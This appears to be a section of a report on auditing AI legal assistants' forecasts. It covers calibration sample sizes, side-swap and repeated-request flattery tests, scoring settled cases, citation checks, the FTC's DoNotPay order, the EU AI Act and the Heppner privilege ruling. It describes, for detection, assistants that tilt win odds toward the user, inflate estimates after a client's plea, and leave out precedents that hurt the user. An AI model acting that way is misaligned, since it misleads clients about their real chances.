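| True win rate in the "70%" band | Resolved cases needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 44 |
| 55% | 78 |
| 60% | 172 |
| 65% | 676 |

A small firm that resolves ten such cases a year would need more than 17 years to reach 172. After three years it would have 30 cases and only about an 18% chance of detecting the ten-point error, so finding no error would be almost no reassurance. If the company replaces its model every four months, the firm will also have only three or four forecasts in this band from each version, and most of those cases will end after that version has been retired.

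If the firm tests all the bands together, it needs fewer than 200 cases in total to detect that forecasts are ten points too high on average. But an assistant that overrates weak cases and underrates strong ones could pass that test.

Firms that use the same product with the same prompt can also pool their results. Twenty firms with ten cases each per year would have 200 a year, and a bar association or a malpractice insurer could collect them. Models would still be replaced quickly, so firms should keep a copy of each closed case's file as it stood on the forecast date and run each new version on it. This works best for cases that ended too recently for their results to be in the new version's training data.

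A large insurer has plenty of cases, but many may be related. If claims come in groups of ten about the same defective product, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the auditor needs 1.9 times as many cases, or about 327. Running the 5% test at five evenly spaced points as results accumulate also raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14%. The auditor should therefore set the dates of the checks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each one.

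### Two tests that need no result

A firm can test an assistant for flattery in an afternoon, without waiting for any case to end. In a side-swap test, the auditor submits the same complete file twice, once as the claimant and once as the defendant, and asks each time for the claimant's chance of winning. If the assistant estimates 62% when the user is the claimant and 44% when the user is the defendant, it has an 18-point slant toward the user.

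Language models can give different answers to identical requests, so one pair of answers is weak evidence. If repeated answers on a file have a standard deviation of eight points, the difference between two single answers has a standard deviation of about 11. Averaging ten answers for each side cuts that to under four. The auditor also needs a range of files, because the slant can differ between them. If it varies with a standard deviation of 15 points, 50 files give an 80% chance of detecting an average slant of six points.

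The repeated-request test checks whether a client's hopes change the forecast. The auditor asks for the odds, then writes something like "I really need some good news, are you sure it isn't higher?" The plea adds no new facts, so the estimate should not change. In a comparison conversation, the auditor replaces the plea with a neutral request to restate the estimate. If the forecast rises from 45% to 53% after the plea and from 45% to 46% after the neutral request, the plea raised it by seven points more than the neutral request did.

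The auditor should include some conversations in which the client supplies a relevant new fact, such as the salesperson's email promising to cover the bakery's lost business. An assistant that ignores the email is stubborn, but it would get a perfect result if the audit had no such conversations.

Failing the side-swap test proves that the assistant has made an error. If the answers average 62% and 44% over a set of files, at least one average must be nine points or more away from the true win rate, whatever that rate is. Without the case outcomes, though, the auditor cannot tell which version's answers are less accurate, and the claimant's could even be correct.

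Passing both tests proves much less. An assistant that gives every claimant a 70% chance, whoever asks and however they ask, will pass, but if claimants win half the time, its estimates are 20 points too high on average. An assistant that learned from a misleading sample of published judgments can also pass, because it repeats the same error to both sides. The tests can rule out a product quickly, but showing that its probabilities are calibrated requires comparing them with actual case outcomes.

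### Scoring cases that settle

An auditor who scores only the cases that reach judgment can badly misjudge an assistant's calibration, because some kinds of case settle more often than others. Suppose an assistant gives each of 100 claimants a 70% chance of winning at trial. Fifty have strong cases with a 90% chance of winning, and fifty have close cases with a 50% chance, so 70% is right on average. If 45 of the strong cases and ten of the close ones settle, five strong cases and 40 close ones remain. Claimants can expect to win about 54% of these, so the assistant looks overconfident by about 16 points.

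The bias can also hide overconfidence. If claimants with weak cases accept small settlements, the cases that reach trial will be stronger than average, and the assistant's inflated odds may look accurate.

The remedy is the three-outcome score described earlier, which adds the squared errors for a win, a loss and a settlement. A forecaster who gave the base rates (22%, 44% and 34%) for every case in the court files that Lera and colleagues studied would average about 0.64. An assistant tested on such files has to score below that to be useful.

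The auditor should also check each outcome separately. Lera and colleagues' model was better at identifying wins (AUROC 0.81) than settlements (0.74). It also predicted settlement too often: it identified 84% of the documents from cases that settled, but only 57% of its settlement predictions were right. A single overall score would not show that weakness, which would matter to a client deciding whether to wait for an offer.

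"Settlement" also covers very different results. In the $200,000 claim described earlier, going to trial was worth $60,000 on average, so settling for $5,000 would be a poor result and settling for $100,000 a good one. The auditor can split settlements at a figure set in advance, such as $60,000, and score four outcomes. Law firms and insurers can do this more easily than courts because they know what their clients received. An auditor who relies on court records should read the final documents in at least a sample of cases, because the official codes for how cases ended are often wrong, as Lera and colleagues note.

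### Citations and omitted authority

The auditor can check citations right away. For each citation in a random sample, the auditor checks whether the authority exists, whether the quotations match, and whether the source supports the point. The auditor should keep the three error rates separate, because misdescribed cases are much harder to catch than nonexistent ones. If the auditor finds no fabrications among 300 citations, the true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 1%.

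Omissions are harder to find because nothing on the page looks wrong. An auditor can start with decided cases in which the court relied on a precedent that hurt one side. The auditor gives the assistant the file as it stood before the decision, asks for advice, and checks whether the advice mentions the precedent. The auditor should also include some files with no such precedent, to catch an assistant that warns about everything.

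Swapping the user's side can also show whether the assistant omits harmful precedents. For example, across 60 files, each run from both sides, the assistant might mention the key precedent 54 times when it helps the user and 42 times when it hurts. Ignorance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the assistant had the same material to search both times. The auditor should run this check on advice to the client, where omitting a harmful precedent does the most damage, and separately on draft briefs, where the duty to disclose is narrower.

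Researchers have carried out parts of such an audit. Lera and colleagues hid later documents from their model, and the *Chatrie* testers published predictions before the ruling. The 2010 study of US attorneys came closest to the full design, but it audited lawyers rather than an AI assistant. None of these projects followed an assistant's forecasts for real clients until the clients' cases ended.

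### Evidence for accuracy claims

A company that advertises an AI legal service without testing it can face a complaint from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The FTC's *Complaint* against DoNotPay concerned an online subscription that the company promoted as "the world's first robot lawyer". It alleged that DoNotPay had not tested whether the service performed like a human lawyer and had hired no attorneys to check its quality. A user who wanted to sue over an assault would describe the incident in a short phrase and receive a half-page demand letter.

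DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court decided whether they were true. The FTC made the settlement final in January 2025, requiring the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 (FTC, 2025). The FTC's *Decision and Order* prohibits the company from making claims about the service's performance without competent and reliable evidence. That rule would cover a claim that the service predicts 85% of cases correctly.

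The order binds only DoNotPay and people acting with it, and it sets no minimum accuracy. DoNotPay could sell poor forecasts and still comply, as long as it didn't overstate their accuracy. But two of the order's terms would suit any audit. DoNotPay must keep tests and complaints that cast doubt on an advertising claim, along with the evidence that supports it, for five years after it last makes the claim. The FTC may also pose as a customer without warning, and a regulator could do the same to run the side-swap and repeated-request tests on a public chatbot.

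### Tools for courts and tools for clients in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts stricter requirements on "high-risk" systems, including ones meant to ensure accuracy. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the high-risk category for justice covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. Clients and their lawyers do not act on a court's behalf, so their tools fall outside this category.

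The classification depends on the provider's intended use. A model that forecasts the bakery's chances for its owner would be outside the justice category, while a version sold to judges to suggest how precedents apply to the bakery's facts would be inside it. A judge's review of the output would not by itself take the tool out of the category. The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* also lists software that drafts small-claims decisions as high-risk, but not a court website's chatbot that explains deadlines. The category covers tools for arbitrators if the arbitration's outcome has legal effects for the parties.

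The EU postponed these rules until December 2, 2027, partly because technical standards were late, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. An EU court that wants to test a forecasting tool now will therefore have to choose its own measure of calibration.

France limits what an auditor may analyze. Article 33 of its 2019 justice reform makes it an offense to reuse the identity data of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict their professional practices, according to a minister's answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, by the legal-analytics developer pommedeterresautee, recounts the fear behind the ban, which was that scoring judges would let litigants shop for a favorable court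 and make individual judges targets.

An auditor in France can still sort errors by type of claim, but sorting them by named judge could break this law. The restriction may reduce accuracy only slightly, since judges' records added little to Lera and colleagues' forecasts.

### Keeping the log confidential

A careful log of forecasts also lists the weaknesses in a client's case, which would be useful to an opponent. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could inspect a defendant's conversations with Anthropic's Claude (*Memorandum*, 2026). Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to work out possible defenses after learning he was a target of the investigation. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges when they searched his home.

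Heppner argued that attorney-client privilege protected the documents, partly because he had later shared them with his lawyers. Rakoff disagreed, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner could not expect confidentiality when Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to third parties. Sharing the documents with his lawyers afterward did not make them privileged. Any privileged information from his lawyers that he had typed into Claude also lost its protection.

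A separate rule, the work product doctrine, protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that it did not apply because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it "might arguably" have functioned like a lawyer's agent, whose communications can be privileged.

Other courts do not have to follow *Heppner*. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different conclusion about AI-generated material the same month. The *Heppner* court also did not decide what happens when a law firm runs its own assistant under a contract that keeps the data confidential.

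Until courts settle that question, a firm has good reason to have its lawyers direct the audit and to use a service that doesn't train on its data or share it. If clients try the repeated-request test at home, the other side might later obtain the conversation. A pooled audit can avoid much of the risk by collecting only the model version, forecast date, type of claim, probabilities and result, without names or case files. Firms can send those entries after each case ends, when the opponent can no longer use a 12% forecast to lower its settlement offer.
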